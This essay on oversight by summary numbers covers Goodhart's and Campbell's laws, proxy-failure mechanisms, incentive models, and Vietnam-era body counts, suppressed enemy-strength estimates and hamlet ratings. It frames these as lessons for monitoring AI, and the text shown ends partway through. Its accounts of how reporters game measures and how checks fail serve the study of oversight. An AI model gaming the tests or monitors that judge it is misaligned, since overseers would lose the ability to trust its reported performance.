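# Oversight by dashboard: how countable measures misled past control systems, and what that shows about monitoring AI

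## Proxies, targets and the ways a measure can mislead

Oversight by dashboard means supervising work through summary numbers without seeing the work itself. Governments and companies have supervised wars, hospitals, police forces, refineries and reactors this way since the 1960s, and AI developers now rely heavily on test scores and automated monitors to judge their systems. The method appeals to ministers and generals because they cannot visit every hospital ward or village. It has led to some notorious failures, but there is also a large body of research in which simple formulas did better than the experts they competed with. A few ideas from economics, psychology and statistics help explain both the failures and the successes.

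### The basic terms

A proxy is something countable that stands in for what one wants to know but cannot count directly; *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines a social indicator in much the same way. A parent reads a thermometer to judge whether a child is ill, and American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy bodies to judge whether they were winning. A target is a value of a measure to which someone has attached rewards, penalties or permissions. A restaurant that promises a free pizza if delivery takes more than thirty minutes has given its drivers a target. A dashboard is a regular display of summary measures, named after the panel where a driver reads the fuel level without looking into the tank.

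Something is legible when it has a standard form that a distant authority can read and compare. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) for the way states remade names, land and towns so that officials could tax and administer them from afar. Neighbours can find the blue house behind the mill without a house number, but an ambulance crew from the next county may need one. Scott worried about the local knowledge that fits no standard form and so goes unseen by officials. Legibility also protects officials. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), drawing on older studies of auditing, notes that institutions rely on formal indicators partly because they can defend them when held to account.

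Reliability is the degree to which different observers give the same thing the same rating. Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what its users want it to measure. Two teachers who both mark essays by length will agree almost perfectly, but their marks will be a poor guide to how well the pupils argue. Reliability is much easier to check, because a second marker is enough. Checking validity requires some other evidence of what the proxy stands for, and overseers use proxies because that evidence is hard to get.

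How informative a measure is and what behaviour it encourages are separate questions. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, modelled a political leadership that can observe only a metric, not its army's actions or their real effect. How much the leadership learns depends on whether the metric rises and falls with real success, while the army's incentives depend on whether a little more effort of a given kind changes the metric and real success by similar amounts. A thermometer gives excellent information about a fever, but a nurse offered a bonus for normal temperatures could earn it with cold flannels. This is gaming, which means improving the number without improving the thing it stands for. An ice-cream seller's takings vary so much with the weather that the owner can learn little from one month's figures, but a commission on them still gives the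 seller good reason to do the job well. Blanken and Lepore also find that a leadership that undervalues incentives when choosing its metrics gets systematically over-optimistic information.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for money growth to help control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one way of adding up cash and deposits) that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of this, but Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he offered Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure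 on it to control something. In his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

Financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset, as McIntyre (2000) notes, so when a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, money moves into another kind that it does not count. Goodhart also points out, as popular versions of his law do not, that authorities want to show they have met their targets and may not intervene when they notice someone manipulating the result. The people who use a measure, as well as those who report it, can therefore have a reason to let it mislead.

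The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following an essay by Keith Hoskin. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article about the auditing of British universities. Writers have since applied it far outside that setting; *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. Strathern's own example was the examination. Once everybody expects candidates to do well, the results no longer distinguish between them, which is a slightly different problem from Goodhart's.

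Both wordings are too strong if taken literally, because a measure can remain reliable after it becomes a target. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* cites a counterexample from the economist Noah Smith. People who wash their hands more catch fewer infections. Governments acted on this by passing rules and teaching hand-washing in schools, and the relationship held, presumably because hand-washing itself prevents infection, so encouraging it also served the real goal.

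The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, formulated a similar law in the same decade, arguably before Goodhart, according to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The indicator can therefore become false, and its use can also damage the work it is meant to measure.

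One of Campbell's examples was Chicago, where elaborate precautions protected the vote and hardly any protected the census. People still trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the vote, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for much. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them by each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, then argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. An outside evaluator caught them. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He still thought tests could be good indicators of what pupils had learned under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence.

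### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

Neither law explains when a measure will fail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which one can fail. In their basic set-up, a regulator has a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold on that proxy.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing but chance. Suppose a ministry scores its hospitals, each score is true quality plus random noise, the noise has nothing to do with quality, and the two have equal variance across hospitals. One hospital reports a score 4 points above average. Quality and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to any one hospital's lead, and the best estimate of its true quality is only 2 points above average. For bell-shaped distributions the general rule is:

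expected true lead = reported lead × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the noise. When the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If the ministry then averages two independent scores, N halves, the fraction rises to two thirds, and an average lead of 4 points implies an expected lead in true quality of about 2.7. If the noise instead has three times the variance of quality, the 4-point lead on a single score implies an expected lead of only 1. Nobody in this example has cheated or tried to influence the score. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the effect occurs with every inexact measure. The central banks of the 1970s probably experienced some of it too, because each had picked the aggregate with the best record to date, and part of a best record is usually luck.

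Bell-shaped noise is the mild case, because a stricter threshold still selects for better actual performance. Hospitals that report a lead of 8 points are on average 4 points better. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study heavy-tailed errors, where enormous discrepancies between measure and goal are far more common than under a bell curve. They construct an example of over-optimisation, in which pushing the measure harder eventually stops serving the goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point where this happens in advance.

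Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases outside the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An insurer who uses years of ordinary weather to estimate the damage at each reading will then underestimate the damage from a hurricane, even though the estimates were accurate for the winds they were based on.

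In causal Goodhart, the overseer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the target. Suppose a planner uses an accurate map of wind speeds to find the windiest valley, then fills it with windmills. Enough windmills will slow the wind, and the map will no longer be accurate there. This can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with goals of their own. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant qualify with "supposedly", the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. Campbell's law falls mostly into this category.

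Several of these problems often occur at once, and they call for different remedies. A second measurement helps against noise, but recounting the dead snakes would not have exposed the cobra breeders. An inquiry that finds no cheating does not show that the measure is reliable, since chance, extremes and the overseer's own actions can distort it even when everyone is honest.

### Rewards for the countable part of a job

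A reward can also do harm when people respond to it honestly and work harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills tested.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants two things from a worker but can measure only one, and the worker divides their attention between the two. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that up to this amount they do not mind how they divide it. On a fixed wage, the employer can therefore ask for a sensible division and get it. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measurable task, the worker loses money by spending time on the other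 task and stops doing it. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer therefore does best to pay no bonus.

When the two tasks compete less, some bonus may still be worthwhile. With a perfectly accurate measure, the best bonus equals the value of one more unit of countable work minus the value of the uncountable work it displaces. Suppose another unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 10 and a unit of higher-order teaching is worth 8. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces three quarters of a unit, the best bonus is 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces three quarters of a unit and higher-order teaching is worth 16, the result is 10 − 12 = −2, and the school should not pay for test scores at all. A better test would not help, because the example already assumes a perfect one and the problem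 is that nobody can measure the higher-order teaching.

Some patterns in business fit the model, though they don't test it. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and the factories that use them often monitor quality closely as well. The model's conclusions also depend heavily on the assumption that workers will do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. If they won't, a flat wage won't get it done either. The model suggests splitting the job, which doesn't require a better measure. One person does the measurable tasks and earns a bonus on them, and a salaried colleague does the rest.

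### Formulas against experts

An overseer who distrusts measures may not do better by relying on experienced people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert predictions about people with predictions from a formula or table. The formula did as well or better in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

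A 1928 study may be the oldest comparison of expert judgment with a simple count. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and counted, for each man, how many of 21 facts (such as age, type of crime and earlier offences) experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the prospects of parolees. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

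Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies, covering medical diagnosis, success in training, bankruptcy and many other subjects. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were about even in 64, and the experts did better in 8. In most of them the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

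These results do not contradict Goodhart or Campbell, because the studies tested numbers as information and rarely as targets. The Illinois prisoners could not have adjusted their records to suit a formula that did not yet exist, and whether they later kept or broke parole did not depend on the score. The formulas also relied on human judgment. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment, the inputs included psychiatrists' own ratings of their patients, which were often highly interpretive. A scale that added up 30 such items combined the observations better than the psychiatric staff did, correctly identifying 85% of the patients who would not improve, against the staff's 49%.

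### Five questions for each case

The evidence for formulas comes from settings where little depended on the number and there was a clear outcome to check it against. Wars, hospitals and AI laboratories seldom meet either condition, and some fall much further short than others. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them comparable.

1. What did the overseer have to know? "Are we winning?" and "is this plant safe?" are much harder to settle than whether a man broke his parole.
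2. What did people count in its place, and how closely had anyone shown that the count tracked the answer?
3. Who reported the number? A unit that reports on itself has opportunities that a thermometer lacks.
4. What hung on the number: money, promotion, permission to go ahead, or nothing much? Readers' careers count here as well as reporters'.
5. What independent check existed, meaning a second measurement by people or instruments that do not gain from the first one looking good? Texarkana had its outside evaluator. Without one, the schools would have seen only that the scores had gone up.

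## Body counts and estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam, 1961–1968

From late 1961 the United States sent growing numbers of military advisers, and from 1965 combat units, to help the government of South Vietnam fight the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency that North Vietnam supported and reinforced with its own regular troops. Vietnam had no front lines, so American commanders had to judge whether they were winning without the evidence they had relied on in earlier wars. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) compares their position with Normandy in 1944, where an officer could follow progress on a map by the troops ashore, the ports taken and the lines crossed, and could see whether killing Germans was leading anywhere. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) describes Viet Cong units that suffered terrible losses, waited for the Americans to leave and then carried on as before.

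### McNamara's statistics

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, began his career using statistics to help manage the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War. He wanted briefings full of figures and remembered the figures remarkably well. In May 1962 he told the reporter Neil Sheehan, "Every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war". The former CIA officer Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, quotes this alongside many equally hopeful remarks by other officials. The historian Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, doubts that the military would have relied much less on statistics without McNamara. Officers supplied them gladly, and their briefings remained heavily statistical long after he left.

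The easiest things to count were American and South Vietnamese efforts, such as fortified villages built and supplies delivered. These counts showed little about whether the government was gaining on the insurgents, and pressure to raise them could waste the effort. In 1964, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. One commander later recalled that the patrols concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and neglected places where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong. The number of searches could therefore rise without any false reports, even as the patrols became less useful.

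To judge results, officials in the early 1960s looked mainly at two ratios, comparing the men each side lost and the weapons each side captured. The weapons figures were much more reliable than the casualty figures. Figures on friendly forces also varied in quality, often depending on who reported them. Moïse considers the weekly totals of American combat deaths quite accurate, but South Vietnamese officers kept soldiers on their rolls who did not exist or did not serve, and pocketed the pay. General William Westmoreland, who took over the American command in June 1964, thought such soldiers might make up 10% of the force, while the American adviser John Paul Vann thought they made up 20%.

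In October 1963 Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to argue that the war was going badly. Since July, Viet Cong casualties, weapons losses and defections had fallen while Viet Cong attacks had increased. The South Vietnamese government might have slipped back to its military position of six months to a year earlier. In a summary reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Hughes's bureau conceded that the statistics were neither fully trustworthy nor entirely satisfactory. McNamara was furious, Moïse writes, and asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk to make sure it did not happen again. By December McNamara was admitting that the war was going badly, and he stopped pressing his subordinates for statistics that showed progress. General Paul Harkins, Westmoreland's predecessor, kept pressing for them until he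 left.

McNamara may have believed the good news less than he let on. *The Fall of 1963* argues from newly available documents that he was not optimistic in private. In February 1964 Washington received the military's own review of 1963, which showed downward trends in almost every area. Officials also discovered that the situation had been "worse all along than reports had indicated", according to the Pentagon's secret history of the war (*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1*).

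### Attrition and the crossover point

At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Rusk gave Westmoreland several goals for the year, including bringing more of the population into secure areas and eliminating enemy troops as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Daddis writes that Westmoreland thought this second goal, attrition, had to come before any major effort at the others. His army could not launch large ground invasions of Laos or North Vietnam, so it had to wear the enemy down inside the South.

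The underlying model is a simple sum:

enemy strength at the end of a period = strength at the start + recruits from the South + infiltrators from the North − losses

The crossover point comes when the enemy loses more troops than it gains through recruitment and infiltration. Its force then shrinks, and if it shrinks far enough, its leaders may give up.

Systems Analysis, a Pentagon office that worked for an assistant secretary of defense rather than for the generals, estimated how many new men the enemy's regular combat units took in during 1966. Its papers appear in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, edited by Thayer (1975). The units had 92,300 men in December 1965 and lost about 44,900 over the next year to death, wounds, capture and desertion, but finished the year with 112,900. They must therefore have taken in 65,500 men, 44,900 to replace their losses and 20,600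 to account for their growth. American intelligence accepted that 55,300 had infiltrated from the North, which left about 10,200 southern recruits, or 850 a month. At that rate of replacement, enemy losses would have had to be nearly 50 percent higher to reach the crossover point. The analysts thought the result reasonable but warned that they had built it on "a pyramid of unsubstantiated assumptions".

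The sum is true by definition, but the strategy also depended on three other conditions. North Vietnam had to be unable or unwilling to send more men as its losses rose. American operations, rather than the enemy's own decisions, had to determine how many men the enemy lost. Headquarters had to know enemy strength and losses well enough to recognise the crossover. Askonas thinks the Americans vastly underestimated both the casualties the enemy was prepared to take and its ability to limit them by declining to fight. In September 1968 Systems Analysis estimated that the enemy had enough manpower to sustain that year's rate of losses for at least three more years.

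### How headquarters counted the dead

Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), based its figure for enemy losses mainly on bodies troops counted on the battlefield. For every 100 bodies it added 28 men, and by 1967 it added 35, to account for wounded men who would die elsewhere or never fight again. It counted prisoners and defectors separately.

Even honest officers found it hard to count the bodies. The enemy tried to carry away their dead, jungle and swamp hid others, and snipers could make searching too dangerous. Nobody could inspect most of the places that artillery and aircraft had hit. The analysts at Systems Analysis added that officers came under strong pressure to estimate, and perhaps exaggerate, when a count made a battle look unfavourable.

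Much of that pressure came from MACV, and reporting low counts hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that superiors radioed after a battle to ask for the body count and, when he said he didn't know, told him to make one up. Askonas notes that field commands usually lasted six or twelve months. A commander could raise his body count in that time but could not show much progress in building up local government. Some commanders refused to chase high counts. Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told HistoryNet that he neither knew his division's body count nor cared much about it.

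Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, later sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, according to War Room, the journal of the US Army War College. The bookseller World of Books gives the response rate as 67%, or about 116 men. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the body count was "often inflated", a phrase quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. One wrote that many commanders had sent in false reports to avoid losing their jobs. Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard Army brigadier general and professor dies at 91* (2013), includes a story about a colonel who told his general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find, apparently threatening to replace him.

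Captured weapons offered a rough check on body counts. During Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, almost fifteen bodies for each weapon. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, since survivors would want to save rifles as well as bodies. Even so, officials working to win over the rural population were furious at the methods of the division, whose commander, Julian Ewell, received a promotion.

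The national total was not necessarily far too high. Moïse argues that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where anyone could have counted them, and that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. Askonas thinks the national count was within 15 or 20% of the truth because artillery and bombing produced the largest share of it, and assessments of those deaths were more controlled and conservative than the claims of infantry patrols.

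Enemy records provided another check, though not a foolproof one. MACV first studied 70 captured documents, including mess registers and strength reports, and calculated about 58,000 enemy deaths for 1966, reassuringly close to the official 55,500. Systems Analysis found that MACV had treated every document as covering one month. One of them recorded 67 deaths over six months in a unit of 596 men. MACV's method gave that unit a monthly death rate of 11%, when the right figure was 1.9%. With the periods corrected, the estimate fell below the body count. In 1968 the analysts used 84 documents to produce a fuller comparison:

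| Enemy losses, 1965–67 | Official figure | Estimate from captured documents |
|---|---|---|
| Killed in action | 179,100 | 127,400 |
| Died of wounds or disabled by them | 62,900 | 19,400 |
| Died of disease or disabled by it | No estimate | 96,500 |
| Deserted or defected | 38,400 | 133,800 |
| Captured | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| Total | 289,400 | 386,200 |

On these figures the Americans claimed 40% too many battle deaths and still underestimated total losses by a quarter, because they ignored malaria and most desertion. The analysts had little confidence in the disease estimate and expected the true total to lie between 300,000 and 400,000. They had also multiplied their loss rates by MACV's figures for enemy strength, so any error in those figures carried over into their estimates. Still, both this comparison and Moïse's argument suggest that large errors partly cancelled out, by luck and only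 at the national level. A general could learn very little from his battalions' reports about which of them fought well.

### Who started the fighting

Even an accurate body count would have misled Washington if the enemy controlled how many men he lost. Systems Analysis took up this question in its monthly *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, and sent about 350 copies of each issue to offices in the Pentagon, Saigon, the White House and elsewhere. For the May 1967 issue, the analysts classified 56 firefights from 1966, using detailed accounts by military writers. The enemy had attacked or ambushed the Americans in 37 of them, and American troops had walked into a concealed force that was ready for them in another seven, so the enemy had the advantage of surprise in 44 fights, or 79%. A separate Army study of other battles had found that the enemy started the fight 88% of the time.

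The analysts also read reports on 77 American operations. They could not classify most of the enemy deaths because the reports gave too little detail, but 62% of those they could classify had occurred in fights the enemy sought. They concluded that the enemy could cut its losses whenever it chose, by avoiding combat or by switching to mortar attacks, small raids and terrorism. They also concluded that a strategy of attrition could not succeed against an enemy that did this unless American tactics changed.

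In September 1968, after the Tet Offensive, Systems Analysis used a statistical test to examine which side controlled the pace of the war. If the Americans did, deaths on both sides should rise and fall with the number of American and allied operations, and if the enemy did, they should rise and fall with enemy attacks. In the results for January 1966 to June 1968, which Thayer reprints, enemy attacks accounted for 84% of the monthly variation in enemy deaths and 87% of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no relationship with either. The number of days that allied battalions spent on operations accounted for 39% of the variation in enemy deaths. A high body count, which the Americans treated as a sign of progress, therefore tended to mean that the enemy had been attacking.

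The Army staff replied the next month that a side that uses its initiative mainly to avoid battle is not dominant. They proposed to judge initiative by the ability to engage an opponent successfully in decisive combat. They also objected that the test counted an allied operation, which might include a dozen separate fights, the same as a single enemy attack.

The second objection is a good one, and the analysts had called their own statistical findings tentative. A big offensive produces both attacks and deaths, so the correlation can't prove that the enemy could have held down his losses in the same months. The first objection fits the Korean War but not this one. The analysts answered that decisive combat had been a sensible test in Korea, but that an enemy who hoped to outlast the Americans needed above all to control his rate of losses. The American strategy depended on killing enemy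 soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so his ability to avoid battle was the main problem.

Later work partly supported the analysts' earlier findings. In 1969 they examined 68 more engagements from Army historians' reports and found that the enemy had initiated 68% of them, accounting for 77% of enemy deaths and 84% of American deaths. But when they repeated the statistical test in January 1970, they found that the Americans had gained moderate control over deaths on both sides since the offensives of early 1968. The enemy had almost lost the ability to drive up American deaths, though it still had a high degree of control over its own.

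### The order-of-battle dispute

Calculating attrition also required a figure for enemy strength. Intelligence officers kept an order of battle, a list of the enemy's units with the number of men in each. In 1962 MACV listed about 20,000 Viet Cong troops and guessed that there were at least 100,000 irregulars, meaning guerrillas and part-time village militia. By January 1966 its count of regular combat troops was fairly reliable, but its figures for the other categories, though precise, were based on hardly any research. MACV reported exactly 39,175 political workers and officials every month until October 1967, and exactly 112,760 irregulars every month from May 1966 until then.

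CIA analysts suspected that the total was much too low. The most persistent of them, Sam Adams, worked through captured documents and field reports and in December 1966 estimated enemy strength at 600,000. Ford shows that Adams was less isolated than he later claimed. His superior George Carver told other officials in early 1967 that the total might be as high as 500,000. In April McNamara asked the CIA for regular independent estimates, an unusual request to make of a civilian agency.

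MACV's own intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, had reached a similar conclusion. By May 1967 he was ready to double the figure for political workers and raise those for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and blocked the change. McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above the 297,000 already given to reporters. Even his analysts' lowest defensible figures pointed to a total well above 400,000. Gaines Hawkins, who ran the order-of-battle section, privately told a CIA colleague that he agreed with the estimate of 500,000 but could not accept it officially.

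In August Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington to suggest leaving the militia out of the total. MACV had been "projecting an image of success", he wrote, and reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a total of 420,000 or more. Carver flew to Saigon in September to negotiate and reported that MACV was stonewalling, evidently under orders to stay below 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme (the effort to secure the countryside and win over its people), told him over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point", according to a CIA officer's account. Carver gave way after three days, and the two sides agreed on 249,000 troops and 85,000 political workers, with no number for the militia.

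MACV's total then fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October because headquarters no longer included the militia or the political workers, even though the estimates for guerrillas and support troops had risen. The change also distorted the attrition calculation, since a militiaman killed in a fight would presumably still be added to the body count but was no longer included in the enemy strength with which officials compared it. In November the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate with a maximum of 208,000 in its main table. Further into the document, they explained that the enemy's full organisation was considerably larger. A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy's strength was steadily declining.

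MACV argued for excluding the militia because they were part-time, hard to define and poorly documented. Colonel Daniel Graham, who led its team of estimators, dismissed them as having no military significance. Carver later defended the compromise, arguing that the enemy's inability to follow up the Tet Offensive suggested the agreed figures were about right. But he had earlier told the Pentagon that the Viet Cong often gave irregulars combat duties. According to the same CIA officer, Graham later admitted that he had never believed the 300,000 limit he defended. A 1975 article by Adams and CBS's *The Uncounted Enemy* (1982) made the dispute public. McChristian and Hawkins testified against the official figures at the trial of Westmoreland's libel suit over the programme.

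Everyone agreed that North Vietnamese regulars belonged in the total, so disagreement over definitions cannot explain why they were undercounted. In August 1967 Davidson told his officers that the figure for combat strength must show a steady decline, because he was convinced that this reflected reality. Moïse writes that within months the pressure had reached the estimates of regular troops, just as large numbers of them were moving south for the Tet Offensive. MACV's figure for 31 January 1968, as the offensive began, was 55,744. A month later its analysts quietly raised this to 77,800, in a report that apparently never reached the White House. By July they put the January figure at 93,501, which meant that the original count had missed about two in every five men.

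### Why the warnings failed

MACV collected more than 180 measures, Askonas reports, and its computers in Saigon processed them day and night. The measures included ratings of village security, and the military later added counts of trucks on the supply routes through Laos. Daddis wrote his study partly to correct the idea that the Army relied on body counts alone. In Askonas's view, nobody knew what to make of the data because the Americans had no strategy definite enough to show which measures mattered most.

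Komer (1972), in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, tried to explain why officials corrected so little despite recognising many of the problems early. He argued that organisations kept doing what they already knew how to do. Short tours of duty erased institutional memory, career incentives rewarded conformity, and few people analysed performance systematically, because organisations dislike examining themselves. This convincingly explains why the Army kept pursuing attrition. It explains the strength estimates less well, because there officials did examine the evidence and suppressed the result for reasons they wrote down. Komer had been one of those officials, and he accepted some responsibility for American mistakes in general.

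Independent analysts' work could reach senior policymakers. President Johnson apparently read the State Department's gloomy memorandum in December 1963, and a CIA study of August 1966 on the enemy's will to fight made a deep impression on McNamara. But the analysts' own superiors could overrule them. In February 1963 the CIA's director, John McCone, rejected a draft estimate stressing South Vietnam's "very great weaknesses" and told the drafters to consult senior policymakers. The version issued in April included the claim that "Communist progress has been blunted". Reinstein (2018) argues that Kennedy, Johnson and most of their advisers used intelligence to confirm what they already thought, and filtered out analyses suggesting the war was unwinnable.

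Systems Analysis could publish without anyone's agreement, but it could not make anyone act. The first page of every issue carried a notice that the report was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the secretary's views. McChristian and Hawkins had better access to the evidence than almost anyone, but they worked for Westmoreland, who decided which figures left his headquarters.

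The joint estimate of November 1967 was the best opportunity before Tet to show President Johnson that his experts disagreed about enemy strength, because it carried the authority of all the intelligence agencies. Richard Helms, by then director of the CIA, insisted on a single agreed figure, which in practice gave MACV a veto. His biographer Thomas Powers thinks Helms gave in because he was already arguing with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam was working, and did not want a second dispute. Helms could have printed both totals, which differed by some 200,000 men.

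Moïse thinks accurate figures might have led officials to take warnings of an offensive more seriously, but they might also have made little difference. On 8 December 1967 the CIA's station in Saigon reported that enemy documents called for coordinated attacks throughout South Vietnam and that the war was probably nearing a turning point. A week later Carver told the White House that this was not the agency's considered view and that some of the station's assumptions seemed questionable from Washington. The attacks began at the end of January.

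## The Hamlet Evaluation System, 1967–1973

Officials could not tell from the body count or the estimates of enemy strength whether the South Vietnamese government was gaining control of the countryside, where about 13 million people lived in hamlets. In January 1967 the Americans began grading these hamlets every month on a standard worksheet, under the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). Moïse thinks the HES ratings were probably more realistic than the body count or the strength estimates. There is also better evidence about the quality of HES, because the military hired outsiders to test it within its first year.

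### How a hamlet got its grade

From 1964, officials coloured maps to show how firmly the government held each area. The definitions of the colours used words such as "adequate" and "sufficient", which reporters understood differently. *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972) describes a South Vietnamese regiment that moved around several districts of Quang Nam province, staying a few weeks in each. Enemy incidents fell wherever the regiment went, officials recorded the area as more secure, and incidents soared again once the regiment left.

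In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to design a better system. The first version had 191 yes-or-no items for each hamlet. A district had about 50 hamlets on average, so its American adviser would have had to give some 9,500 answers a month. Officials in Saigon thought this was impossible and helped the designers shorten the worksheet. The final version had 18 multiple-choice indicators and a list of questions about problems such as misconduct by troops. Nine indicators dealt with security and nine with development, which covered local administration, health, schools and the economy.

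The adviser, usually an army officer who worked alongside the South Vietnamese district chief, chose one of five descriptions for each indicator. For military incidents, the worst grade, E, meant armed Viet Cong in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day. D meant frequent sniping on the routes to the hamlet and Viet Cong activity inside it at night. An A meant a month without any incident in the hamlet, near it or on the way to the main village.

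American staff at the province reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where a computer converted the letter grades into numbers, from 1 for E to 5 for A, and averaged them. A hamlet with an average of at least 4.5 was rated A, at least 3.5 B, at least 2.5 C, and at least 1.5 D. According to NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, the US National Archives' guide to the surviving files, a hamlet under Viet Cong control received no grades and was counted as "VC".

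Every indicator had the same weight, so good schools could make up for bad security. Take a hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators:

(9 × 2 + 9 × 4) ÷ 18 = 3, a grade of C

Officials generally treated C hamlets as relatively secure, so they would have counted this one as secure even though the Viet Cong were active in it at night. Cooper and colleagues report that high development scores occasionally hid critical security problems in this way.

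Moïse identifies two upward biases in the ratings. The far more important one was that American and Vietnamese officers could influence the grades of areas they were responsible for. They often did, because their careers were more likely to prosper if things seemed to be going well. The second was that if the Viet Cong controlled a place completely, the South Vietnamese government might not recognise it as a hamlet, which left it out of the Viet Cong total. During 1967 the Americans found hundreds of hamlets that had not been on the government's lists. But even if 500 Viet Cong hamlets were missing from the first month's total of 11,830, adding them would have lowered the share graded A to C only from 40% to 38%.

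### The test of 1967

By June 1967 MACV, the American headquarters in Saigon, considered the system ready for a field test and wanted someone other than its own managers to do it. It hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company from Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports the results.

Teams of American officers and civilian analysts began visiting 40 districts in August and interviewed the advisers on condition of anonymity. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The students did not appear to residents to be part of the same project as the Americans. The advisers rated one of the 106 hamlets A and the rest B, C or D. The interviewers did not visit E or VC hamlets, because it was too dangerous.

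The analysts read the interviews and used the official criteria to turn them into grades. They produced one set from what villagers had said, a second from what the hamlet chiefs had said, and a third from their own judgment of both. Then they calculated the correlation between each set and the advisers' grades, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no such relationship.

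| Advisers' grades compared with | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | .07 | Too little information | Too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Analysts | .23 | .53 | .14 |

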